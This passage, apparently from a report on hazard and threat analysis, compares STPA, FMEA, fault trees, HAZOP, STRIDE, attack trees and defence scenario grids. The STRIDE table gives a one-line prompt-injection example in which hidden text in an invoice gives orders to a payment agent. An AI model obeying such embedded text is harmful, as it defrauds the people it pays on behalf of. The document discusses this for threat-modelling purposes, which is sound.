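| Giving the command | The turbine is already too fast, and the controller opens the valve further |
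| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller opens the valve only after the water level has fallen too far |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The controller stops opening the valve before the turbine reaches the necessary speed |

To find the circumstances, the analysts can list the values of everything the command should depend on. In this system the plant is in a normal or an accident state, and the enable signal, which tells the controller to start, is present or absent. The valve position, turbine speed and water flow can each be too high, too low or right. Someone therefore has to judge 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations for one type of unsafe action and one command. This part of STPA is a morphological grid like the one for the invoice.

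Finally, the analysts write **scenarios** that explain how each unsafe action could happen. They follow the loop from sensor to controller to valve and ask at each point what could go wrong. A sensor may fail, feedback may arrive late, a valve may stick, or the process model may be wrong because the designers never thought of some situation. Writing scenarios takes more judgement and experience than filling in the table.

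John Thomas, one of Leveson's former students, argued at the 2013 meeting that his categories of unsafe control action came from control theory and left no logical gaps. The categories may cover every way a known command can be unsafe, but they don't ensure that the control structure includes every relevant controller, command or piece of feedback, or that analysts judge the rows correctly. Bruce Geddes, an engineer on the project that tested the method, recalled dismissing a row in which the turbine was too slow but the water flow was too high. He told Thomas, "That can't be," and Thomas replied that valves leak and things break.

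Thomas said that logical shortcuts could reduce the table to about seven rows, for example by ignoring the valve position whenever the flow is already too high. This makes the work manageable, but it also gives analysts another chance to discard a real threat. Stetkar warned against automating the reduction too far, because some differences between rows matter. He also doubted that anyone would stay alert through a huge table. Thomas had met an engineer who was used to producing analyses of 3,000 to 10,000 pages with another method, and who happily worked through about 200 rows in two days.

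### The blind test

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, wanted better ways to find flaws in digital control systems before installation. Its members complained that a new system might run well for a year and then shut down the plant. The usual method was design failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts take each component in turn and work out what happens if it fails. EPRI's team compared six methods, including design FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, on two systems that had caused trouble in real plants.

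The blind test was on the steam-driven pump. When the reactor needs water, an admission valve begins to let steam through. Once that valve is 17% open, a switch sends the enable signal to the controller, which then regulates the turbine with the governor valve. As a precaution, the controller closes the governor valve if the turbine reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) before that signal arrives, which cannot happen when the turbine starts from rest.

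At the real plant, however, steam leaking through the closed admission valve was turning the turbine at about 700 rpm. The governor valve was wide open, because it resets only when the turbine is almost still. When the operators started a routine test, the turbine passed 1,000 rpm before the enable signal arrived, and the controller cut off the steam. They tried two or three times with the same result. Their display didn't show the turbine speed, so they didn't know the turbine was already turning when they started the test.

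Geddes gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, without telling them what had happened. About three days later, they came back with a list of things that could make the system misbehave. The list included the cause the plant had settled on, an enable signal that came too late. Thomas later summed up the test in his slides, *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, as "STPA identified the problem".

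This result is impressive, particularly because the two analysts had only a simple diagram. But it was a single case. One of the analysts, Thomas, had just finished a doctorate on hazard analysis in the group that developed STPA, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary engineer would do with the method.

The result also depends on how exact a match must be to count. Thomas's slide on the result lists a late enable signal among 14 possible causes, and gives a misaligned switch, a switch that responds too late or a slow valve as possible reasons for it. It doesn't mention a leak or a turbine that is already turning. The unsafe action on the slide is opening the governor valve when the turbine is too fast, whereas at the plant the controller closed the valve when the reactor would have needed water. Geddes, who knew the answer, accepted the match, but a stricter judge might have asked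 for the whole chain of events.

EPRI called this an event in which nothing failed, but Bley objected that the admission valve had leaked. Thomas replied that the designers knew valves leak, and that the surprise was how the control logic responded. The dispute affects the comparison with other methods because an FMEA that lists "admission valve leaks" as a failure would prompt the analyst to consider the leak, although the analyst would still have to work out that it could trigger the protective rule.

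### What the other methods revealed

Geddes told the committee that neither design FMEA nor fault trees would reveal what had gone wrong with the pump. This was his judgement, as the NRC transcript gives no results from a matching test in which blind teams used these methods. EPRI's fault tree analysis had correctly narrowed the search to the governor valve, the only component on its list that the digital system controlled. The analysts stopped there, where EPRI's guide lets them either extend the tree into the controller or switch methods. The functional FMEA, which starts from what the system should do, also ended by recommending closer examination of the controller. Neither analysis went far enough to show whether its method would have found the cause.

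Stetkar said that designers of emergency diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass protective functions of this kind, because an emergency machine must not shut itself down when the plant needs it. He thought the designer of the pump controller lacked that experience. An expert from the right field might therefore have found the conflict without any table, but nobody tested this either.

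In EPRI's other example, older methods did well. Pumps circulated water to cool a plant's condenser, and the control system had main and standby electronics. Analysts using FMEA considered one failure at a time and assumed the standby would take over, so they saw no threat to the system. Fault trees, which handle combinations, showed that certain pairs of faults could stop the plant. In *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, Turner, Wheeler and colleagues count eight pairs of digital faults that could each disable the system without any human error or other hardware fault.

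Using HAZOP, the team found a way one such pair could occur. A facilitator from Rolls-Royce asked them what would happen if a communication module had no signal, which led them to the circuit board that two modules shared. The team had left this board out of its design FMEA, although some members had been doing such analyses for 30 years. At the real plant, technicians replacing a faulty module had dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board and disabled the other module. Valves then closed because they had lost their signal, and the plant shut down.

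Here the test was not blind, because the team already knew about the incident and was checking whether HAZOP would lead them to it. The result still matters for anyone who expects a newer method to replace the older ones. Slides from the NRC's *Evaluating Hazard Analysis Of A Distributed Digital System For Nuclear Reactor Safety*, which cite EPRI among their sources, call fault trees and design FMEA "ineffective" for highly interconnected digital systems. That is too broad a claim about fault trees, which had revealed the dangerous pairs.

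Stetkar partly blamed the FMEA's omission on the people using it, since nothing had prevented them from asking what would happen if the standby electronics failed. He worried that engineers would copy EPRI's example and learn not to ask. He also noticed that a table in the fault tree example listed three ways for a valve to fail but omitted a closed valve opening by itself. David Blanchard, who led that part of the work, believed that the full tree included this failure but could not explain why the table left it out.

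### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees on the same tasks. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups rotated so that each method was used on each system once. The students had two hours of training for each method and two hours for each analysis, and didn't know the researchers' hypotheses.

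The students wrote down software safety requirements, meaning things the software must do or avoid to keep the system safe. These are the average results:

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define efficiency as time alone, so they call STPA less efficient. Per minute, however, the STPA groups reported about 10% more requirements than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault tree groups. The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so they might have added more with a longer session. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, although each average comes from only three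 group reports.

The paper calls the first row "recall", but this report uses the term differently. The three shares add up to exactly 100%. If the researchers had removed duplicates from the combined list, this could happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe. They probably counted repeated requirements separately. In that case, three methods that produced the same ten requirements would each score 33%, even though each had found everything on the combined list. The scores therefore show which method produced the most requirements, but not how much of the real danger any method missed.

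The researchers also counted the requirements that students reported without measuring how many were correct, so padding would have raised a method's score. The design may have favoured STPA in two ways. STPA is meant to produce requirements, while a fault tree explains one unwanted event that the analyst already has in mind. The researchers also sorted requirements into types partly with a scheme from Leveson's own book. The experiment is good evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but weaker evidence that they overlook fewer hazards.

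### When one method finds what another misses

An FMEA focuses on single components, a fault tree on combinations of known causes, and STPA on commands and feedback. Thomas said that the final part of STPA also covers broken components, but Turner and colleagues consider STPA a poor tool for single component failures and tedious for complex systems.

EPRI responded by combining the methods. Geddes expected a reasonable effort with two methods to cost less than pursuing one to its limit. Analysts might use an existing fault tree to find the equipment that matters most, then apply STPA to the software that controls it. If STPA reveals a hazard missing from the tree, they add it. Bley wanted the same analyst or a closely integrated team to do all of this, because separate specialists can each complete their part without seeing how the parts interact. EPRI later built STPA into its own procedure,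 as *Risk Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) describes. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories include a plan to add elements of HAZOP.

Comparing the lists can also give a rough idea of how many threats everyone missed. In the invoice example, the workshop found 12 real threats, the grid found 16, and 10 appeared on both lists. The grid found 10 of the workshop's 12 threats, or 83%. If it found the same share of all the threats, there should be 16 ÷ 0.83, or about 19, in total, close to the true figure of 20. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

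The calculation assumes that a threat found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often untrue, because different analysts may work from the same diagram and miss whatever it leaves out. The estimate will then be too low, and close agreement between the two lists may only reflect shared assumptions. Comparing the lists is more informative when the second team has a different background or different information about the system.

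Regulators have to decide how much to rely on a method whose omissions they cannot see. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes STPA training sessions for about 60 NRC staff. It reports that participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, though Thomas was again both an expert in the method and an author of the evaluation. The staff thought STPA would be a useful addition to their reviews. They were more cautious about cases where a safety system had no backup of a different design and its owner relied heavily on the claim that STPA or a similar method had identified every significant hazard. Such a backup can protect against some hazards that nobody listed, so omissions are more dangerous without it. The staff also noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the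 people doing it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging their competence.

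## Attack trees and threat checklists in software security

Software companies also worry about who does the analysis, because they have many products to check and few security specialists. Microsoft has had written methods for finding security threats since 1999. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) described the version then in use as practical for non-experts and reported that most of its users had at most two hours of training. Attack trees and STRIDE, both from the 1990s, still dominate this work. Attack trees leave the analyst to think of the attacks, while STRIDE, Microsoft's method, supplies a checklist.

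### Schneier's trees

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, applied for a patent on attack trees in December 1996 and presented them to programmers in his 1999 article. Besides the tree for opening a safe, the article includes one for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. PGP users at the time worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Schneier put "read a message encrypted with PGP" at the top of the tree and listed ways to do it. An attacker can break the encryption, but can also record the victim's keystrokes, capture the screen while the victim reads the message, or guess the passphrase. These other attacks are so much easier that key length hardly matters.

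This is the same kind of result as Rasmussen's discovery that small leaks mattered more than the rupture of a large pipe. But it only illustrates the method and doesn't test it, because Schneier already knew about keystroke recorders, and the tree helped him compare them with code-breaking. The tree also covers only one goal. Forging someone's signature needs its own tree, so a team that never thinks of forgery will not find the attacks that lead to it.

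Schneier considered reuse one of the main attractions of attack trees. Once someone has built a tree for PGP, other analysts can include it in a larger tree without knowing how PGP works. This saves a lot of work, but any attack missing from the PGP tree will be missing from every tree that includes it.

### STRIDE and a small diagram

According to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six categories of threat. Analysts using STRIDE first draw a data flow diagram, which has four main kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the analysts' control), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows between them. They then check each element against the categories that apply to it.

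Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Threat Modeling*, set out which categories go with which elements. The examples here come from the invoice system.

| Category | Elements to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | External entities, processes | A fraudster sends an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering: changing data or software | Processes, data stores, data flows | Someone alters a bank account in the supplier database |
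| Repudiation: denying an action | External entities, processes | A supplier denies having asked for a change of account |
| Information disclosure: revealing private data | Processes, data stores, data flows | A competitor reads the prices on an invoice in transit |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable | Processes, data stores, data flows | Thousands of junk invoices keep the agent from paying anyone |
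| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Processes | Hidden text in an invoice gives the agent orders |

A minimal diagram has one supplier, one agent, one supplier database and two data flows: the invoice sent to the agent and the bank details the agent looks up. The supplier needs 2 checks, the agent 6, the database 3 and each flow 3, for a total of 17. One of these checks covers tampering with the database, so the analysts find the altered supplier record even if nobody would have thought of it in a workshop.

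They still have no reason to think about the employee who edits those records, because the diagram does not show one. Hernan and colleagues address this with a rule that every data store needs someone who writes to it, someone who reads from it, and a program in between. In their example, a database of sales figures, the first diagram showed data going in and nobody reading it. The customer had never mentioned the readers, and a designer might have called them out of scope. Applying the rule to the invoice system adds an employee (2 checks), an editing program (6) and two more data flows (6), bringing the total to 31.

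For each check, the analysts consult a catalogue of 12 threat trees, whose leaves are concrete threats such as eavesdropping on an unencrypted connection. They keep the leaves that apply to their system and discard the rest. This form of STRIDE therefore includes attack trees, but other people have already built them.

Hernan and colleagues give a good reason for this checking. Analysts who rely on memory are limited by what they know and by what they "happen to remember at the time". However, they do not promise completeness, and they concede that components which each resist spoofing may become vulnerable when connected, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined. The six categories also assume an attacker, so an agent that pays doubtful invoices because a deadline is close fits none of them unless someone realises that a fraudster could exploit the habit.

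### Ten teams with the same checklist

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how much of the checklist people get through. They taught STRIDE to final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 students in 10 teams analysed a real design for an online newspaper publishing system, and each team could choose which part to analyse. The students had about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour supervised session and around ten days to finish at home. Projects counted for about half of their grade.

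Two of the researchers decided in advance which threats in the catalogue applied to the system. They then marked the teams' reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed.

Checking every element would have produced 214 threats for the average team. However, STRIDE lets a team that finds eavesdropping threatens one data flow record it once and skip the other flows. The researchers therefore counted only how many different leaves of the catalogue each team had found, out of about 60 that applied.

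| | Correct threats | Missed | Incorrect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Team with the fewest correct threats | 8 | 52 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Team with the most correct threats | 53 | 2 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Two strong teams pull the average up. Seven of the ten had a recall below 30%.

The average team spent 25.1 person-hours, about half of them writing up its findings. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching. At that rate, one analyst would need 7 working days for an exhaustive analysis of the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. But the teams that worked longer did not find more threats, so more time would not necessarily have helped.

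It is unclear what the best team did differently. It had the smallest diagram, with only seven elements, and five members instead of the usual four. But another team of five found only 16 threats, and across all ten teams, diagram size did not predict how many threats a team found.

Students in Gettys's parking experiments lacked the headings that would have brought ideas to mind, but Scandariato's students made these omissions with both the headings and the ideas on paper in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues checked the two categories with the most omissions for particular threats that teams kept forgetting, and found none. Their impression was that the length of the list overwhelmed the students. Denial of service had 20 leaves, and teams missed almost three of its threats for each one they found.

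The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated drawing the diagram and matching it to the categories as easy, and searching for threats as normal in difficulty. Teams whose members found the search harder tended to find more threats, with a correlation of 0.81. They may have found it harder because they read the whole list, but with ten teams this is only a guess.

In the third year, another 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had logins and access controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large and they spent almost three times as long. Average precision was 0.76 and average recall was 0.31. Four teams are too few to say much about the difference from earlier years, but the teams clearly still missed most of the threats even when the software was better developed.

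### What the catalogue left out

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if they could match it to a leaf of the catalogue, it applied under the assumptions, and the team described it realistically. A real threat missing from the catalogue would therefore have counted as an error and lowered the team's precision.

The recall of 0.36 is thus the share of a known list that people worked through. It does not measure how much of the danger the list contains. As with a pooled list, recall looks too high if the catalogue leaves out real threats that the teams also missed.

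Using the checklist itself as the reference list seriously limits what the study can show about whether STRIDE is complete. It also makes the study useful, because every missed threat was one that the checklist covered and the team either did not reach or wrongly dismissed. These misses came to almost two thirds of the list. Few other studies separate them from threats that a method could never have found.

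### Attack trees against misuse cases

Other researchers compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are short stories about how someone could abuse a system. To write a misuse case, an analyst starts from an ordinary use, such as "a supplier submits an invoice", and asks how a hostile person could misuse it. For example, a fraudster could submit an invoice in the supplier's name. In their basic forms, both methods rely on security experts to brainstorm without a checklist, starting from an attacker's goal for attack trees and from the system's functions for misuse cases.

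In a study published in 2009, Opdahl and Sindre had 63 students use both methods. The students tended to identify more threats with attack trees, but they did not prefer one method to the other. Scandariato and colleagues, who summarise the work, point out that it did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so some of the extra ones might not have been.

Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. They write that the experiment "confirms" the students' result, and that attack trees "tend to" help people identify more threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, report that the practitioners found more threats with attack trees, but that the difference was not statistically significant. If they are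 right, the result agrees in direction with the student experiments but is weak evidence by itself. Neither Mbaka and Tuma nor Scandariato and colleagues say whether the students' difference was significant, and Scandariato and colleagues write only that attack trees "might lead to" more threats.

Karpati and colleagues also report that misuse cases drew attention to threats from earlier stages of development. They recommend using both methods. This is sensible even if one finds more threats, because a team that starts from what an attacker wants may think of different threats than one that starts from what the software does.

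People outside computer science can use attack trees. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) reports a study of 102 people, 49 of whom had little background in computer science, who worked with trees that show defences as well as attacks. Even a very limited background was enough for people to accept the method. This widens the choice of workshop participants, though people who accept the method won't necessarily find threats with it.

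Most other comparisons of this kind have found neither method better, so how an analyst draws a threat seems to matter less than whether the analyst thinks of it. Scandariato and colleagues mention two such experiments. One, with 75 students, compared misuse cases with diagrams of hostile activity in a business process. The other, with 33 students, compared them with maps of how a misuse travels through a system. Neither found a difference in the number of threats students identified, but students using the maps thought of significantly more countermeasures.

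Researchers have also compared two versions of STRIDE. The usual version checks each element separately. STRIDE per interaction checks pairs of components that communicate, so it might catch some of the threats that Hernan and colleagues feared would appear when parts are joined. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) reports the original experiment. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), that experiment found a significant difference in recall but none in precision or in correct threats per hour. Mbaka and Tuma's replication, with 45 students and a home monitoring system, also found no significant difference in precision or speed, but it did not establish that the two versions were equivalent. It did not measure recall, so it did not test the difference found in the original experiment.

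### Starting with the parts that matter most

People who will not finish a long list could start with its most important part. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues tested this idea at two automotive companies. They compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version some of them had developed earlier. An eSTRIDE team first lists what is worth protecting and rates how much it matters that each item stays secret, correct and available. The team then follows only the highly rated items through the diagram, from source to destination, and skips the STRIDE categories that do not threaten them.

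One company made trucks and analysed a system that lets drivers update a truck's software from a phone. Most of its participants had security training. The other company developed self-driving technology and analysed a test platform, and its participants were security novices. Each company had one team of three or four people per method. The researchers judged which threats were correct and how important they were, and consulted the companies about doubtful cases.

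| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the other teams and about the same number of correct threats per hour. They did not find the high-priority threats any sooner, because they first had to rate everything. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats on the other team's list and four more.

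These counts come from four teams, with no test of statistical significance, and one talented participant could account for much of the gap. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team also had an extra member and worked 80 minutes longer. The result at the self-driving company is more persuasive because the eSTRIDE team there took less time. The method also assumes that people know beforehand which parts matter. Tuma and colleagues say they did not investigate this assumption, although nothing in the two cases contradicted it.

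The overlap between the teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both missed, using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate fish populations. At the truck maker, the teams listed 12 and 13 threats, with 6 on both lists. This suggests a total of 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26, compared with the 19 they found between them. At the self-driving company, the teams listed 40 and 32 threats, with 14 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 32 ÷ 14, or about 91, compared with the 58 they found between them. By these estimates, each team found between 35% and 50% of the threats. This is close to the students' 36%, but doesn't depend on a catalogue as the reference list. The estimates are crude. eSTRIDE is designed to send people to different parts of the system, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too large, while shared documentation increases the overlap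 and makes it too small.

At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team missed six threats that the STRIDE team correctly reported, none of them high priority. It skipped three by using the shortcut for similar elements, and it discussed the other three but decided that the attack was not feasible. The two teams had made different assumptions about the system, so these rejections may have been reasonable under the eSTRIDE team's own assumptions, but its final list did not show that it had considered those three threats.

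The novices at the self-driving company seldom argued about feasibility, and they listed threats about twice as fast as the truck maker's teams. A smaller share of their threats were important (21 of 72, compared with 12 of 25 at the truck maker). The companies analysed different systems, so expertise is only one possible reason. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues compared students with experts in a study of bow-tie analysis, which diagrams the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. The students found most of the experts' threats, as well as some the experts had not identified.

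### Nobody simply brainstormed

None of these experiments included a group that looked for threats without a method. Opdahl and Sindre, and later Karpati and colleagues, compared two ways of organising a brainstorm. Tuma and colleagues compared two checklists, and Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE without a comparison. A company can use the results to help choose between structured methods, but not to estimate how many threats any of these methods would add to an afternoon's discussion among the same people.

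The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from the third year of Scandariato's study. Before using STRIDE, the four teams wrote requirements for controlling who could log in to the newspaper system and what each user could do. They used a general framework for security requirements, without a list of threats. Although the instructions explicitly asked about logins, all four teams neglected them and assumed that some check would exist. Their rules covered creating and changing articles but not deleting them, and no team planned for the failure of an access control.

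After the STRIDE analysis, the same teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also realised that customers need a way to tell the real newspaper site from a fake one, whereas before they had thought only about the site checking its customers. Several of these precautions are basic, which makes their absence from the earlier lists more striking.

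STRIDE probably caused part of the improvement, but the comparison has no control group, and the students had more time and knew the system better on the second attempt. A second look alone may not explain the whole improvement, since Gettys's participants added little when they returned to the parking problem after a week. Scandariato and colleagues offer these observations only as a starting point for a controlled experiment. They also noticed that, after STRIDE, some teams wrote about data stores and technical fixes when they should have written about the information that needed protection.

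### Giving the list to a machine

Microsoft automated threat enumeration well before chatbots arrived. When Scandariato's study began, the company offered a prototype that generated a very long list of possible threats from a data flow diagram, and the user had to remove those that did not apply. Microsoft later replaced the prototype with a tool that showed only which threat categories applied to which elements of the diagram, so users had to find the threats themselves.

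Generating the list shifts the work from searching for threats to checking them. If a person needs five minutes to judge each of the 214 threats in an average exhaustive list, checking takes almost 18 hours, compared with the roughly 12 hours that the average team spent searching. A language model would therefore be most useful if it could judge which threats apply to a particular system, or suggest ones that are not in the catalogue.

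Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment on the first of these uses. Participants read descriptions of possible threats to two common software tasks, updating code on GitHub and launching a program on the Kubernetes cloud platform, and decide which are real. Half are bogus. One group has a data flow diagram and advice from ChatGPT, two groups have one aid each, and the last has neither. The researchers tried out the design on 41 master's students and planned to run it with professionals.

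One of their bogus threats shows why checking is hard. In it, an attacker with no special permissions submits code to a GitHub repository to prepare for a second attack. The category, location and motive all look right, but GitHub lets owners protect parts of a repository, and that protection blocks the attack when switched on. To reject the threat, a reviewer has to know how the owner set up the repository, just as the analyst of the invoice system had to know how the clerk makes decisions.

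Mbaka and Tuma wrote the bogus threats themselves, so the examples do not show how often a model would invent one. They expect people who trust the model's first answer to accept more false threats. Some tools already used language models to generate STRIDE lists when they wrote, and because models make things up, they suggest treating the output as extra material for the analyst. They also cite research by Chen and colleagues in which ChatGPT and Bard, an early Google chatbot, sometimes endorsed popular misconceptions about security. The error became more common when the researchers repeated the question, so asking a model again may not be a reliable way to catch its mistakes.

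Mbaka and Tuma chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rate would be a poor guide to theirs. Even with a better model, the experiment would measure how well people separate real threats from false ones, with or without help, because participants receive the threats ready-made. It would not test whether a model finds threats that people overlook.

A program that copied out every applicable leaf in the catalogue would score 100% recall on Scandariato's measure without finding any threat that was new to the catalogue's writers. Testing whether a method finds new threats would require a reference list from outside the catalogue, such as a list of later attacks on the same system.

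## Norwegian defence planning and the attempt to cover every threat

Analysts can use later events as an outside check on their threat categories if they write the categories down first. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI, from its Norwegian name) has kept a record of its categories since 2006. It advises Norway's government on what the armed forces should be able to do, and bases its advice on a set of scenarios meant to cover every external threat to the country.

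Planners want this breadth because forces take years to build. *Norwegian long-term defence analysis* (Vatne, Køber and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that looks up to 20 years ahead. FFI's analysts write scenarios, work out what the armed forces would have to do in each, and express those tasks as capabilities, such as finding and attacking submarines. They then compare these capabilities with the forces that Norway has or plans to buy. They consider an investment in a military system unjustified if they cannot find a plausible scenario that needs it. If the scenarios omit a threat, Norway could therefore lack the means to meet it.

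The same reasoning makes completeness easier to achieve. FFI only wants its scenarios, taken together, to require every capability that a real crisis would. It doesn't expect a real crisis to match any one of them. Planners who overlook an attack on a northern port but include one on a northern airfield may still buy the right forces. An omission does damage when the missed threat requires a capability that none of the scenarios require.

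Vatne and colleagues give an example of the benefit. Between the end of the Cold War and 2014, Russia largely dropped out of Norwegian public debate as a threat, and the armed forces were most visible in the Balkans, Afghanistan and Libya. FFI kept an attack on the Norwegian mainland among its scenarios. Without that scenario, they write, Norway could have discarded several important capabilities. This is FFI's view of its own work, but it is plausible, since a group asked at the time to name likely threats might well have left Russia out.

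### From 4,096 combinations to 240 pairs

Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018), explains how FFI built its set. He rejects the best-known way of writing scenarios, which analysts at the oil company Shell developed in the 1970s. They started from the forces driving the oil market and worked towards a handful of possible futures. Johansen argues that this approach keeps planners close to visible trends, whereas wars are rare and often grow out of accidents and misperceptions. He uses morphological analysis instead, in five steps that go back to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky:

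1. State the problem as exactly as possible.
2. Break it into dimensions, and give each one a list of values that covers every possibility without overlap.
3. Arrange the values in a grid, like the one for the invoice.
4. Remove the inconsistent configurations.
5. Survey the remaining ones and select those to use.

The fourth step looks hopeless even for a modest grid. Six dimensions with four values each produce

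4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4,096 configurations.

Reading them at one minute each would take 68 hours. But a configuration is inconsistent if any two of its values contradict each other, so analysts can check pairs of values instead. Six columns form 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs of columns, and each pair of columns contains 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. That makes 15 × 16 = 240 checks, which would take four hours at the same speed. Each pair of values occurs in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 configurations, so rejecting one pair removes all 256. Checking pairs saves more time on larger grids, since a seventh column of four values would quadruple the configurations to 16,384 but raise the number of pairs only to 336.

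Analysts can reject a pair as logically inconsistent, because the definitions contradict each other, or as empirically inconsistent, which Johansen defines as resting on impossible or "highly improbable" assumptions. Judging what is improbable brings forecasts into a procedure that was supposed to avoid them. According to Johansen, the check often removes more than 90% of a grid.

Checking values only in pairs can let through a configuration in which three values are incompatible even though any two of them fit together. Analysts can catch this error when they read the remaining configurations. A wrongly rejected pair is much harder to notice, because the check removes every configuration containing that pair before anyone reads it.

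### Norway's grid

FFI first used the method for a defence review in 2006. A small group of experts asked what types of actor could threaten Norway's security, what goals they might have, what methods would serve those goals, and what means those methods would require. For each column, the group started with the most and least extreme values and then added the values in between.

| Actor | Goal | Method | Means |
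|---|---|---|---|
| State | Regime change | Military control of the entire territory | Large-scale military force |
| Network | Political concessions | Military control of part of the territory | Limited military force |
| Business enterprise | Military exercises or intelligence gathering | Denying access to an area | Large-scale non-military force |
| Individuals | Economic gain | Symbolic use of force | Limited non-military force |
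| | | Peacetime operations | Economic sanctions |
| | | Attack on infrastructure or population | Other means |
| | | Economic force | |
| | | Criminality | |

The grid has four actors, four goals, eight methods and six means, which combine into 768 configurations. There are 176 possible pairs of entries from different categories. After the group had checked these pairs, 12 configurations remained, fewer than 2% of the total. Johansen sorted these 12 into six scenario classes.

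| Scenario class | Surviving configurations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of Norway with large forces to win political concessions |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses smaller forces to seize territory, deny access to an area, or strike infrastructure or people |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state applies pressure with military threats or economic sanctions |
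| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or people for political ends |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for profit |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state exercises its forces or gathers intelligence |

The group ruled out the conquest of all Norway. It considered Russia the only country that might attempt this, and judged that the necessary build-up would give Norway and its NATO allies time to put a defence in place. It therefore rejected the pair "state" and "control of the entire territory". It also dropped regime change as a goal, because it believed that only full occupation could bring this about. Removing one goal and one method cuts the grid from 768 configurations to 4 × 3 × 7 × 6 = 504.

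Cost also keeps some threats out of FFI's plans. In 2020, Vatne and colleagues listed a full invasion and a nuclear attack among the scenarios outside the current set, explaining that some conceivable threats are too unlikely to justify the expense of preparing for them and that Norway leaves nuclear deterrence to NATO. This is a reasonable way to set a budget, but threats excluded for these reasons should be listed separately from threats that cannot happen.

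### Georgia, 22 July and Crimea

In August 2008, Russia invaded Georgia. *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging* (Johansen, 2022), a report on revising the scenario classes, describes the war as effectively a strategic attack. Russia used large forces to take control of part of Georgia, aiming to keep the country out of NATO. In 2011, Anders Behring Breivik bombed the government quarter in Oslo and shot young people at a political summer camp on the island of Utøya. His attack also matched a surviving configuration, in which an individual seeking political change attacks people and infrastructure with limited non-military force.

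These matches are weak evidence that the method works, because the categories are so broad that they are easy to match. In many wars, a state seizes part of its neighbour's territory, and almost any group of experts would have listed terrorism in 2006, five years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

But they can fail, as they did when Russia began its operation against Crimea in March 2014 and FFI struggled to place it in the grid. At first it was unclear who was behind it and what they wanted. There was no open fighting, and the troops might have been regular soldiers, civilians in uniform or soldiers "on holiday". An armed uprising followed in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, and Russia then tried to influence the Brexit vote and the American presidential election in 2016. Johansen concedes that the grid offered no obvious way to classify such events.

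A defender of the classes could have called Crimea a strategic or limited attack, since a state had used troops to take territory. Whether an event fits a class depends partly on how generously the analyst describes it and how much the analyst knows at the time. FFI deserves some credit for counting Crimea as a failure.

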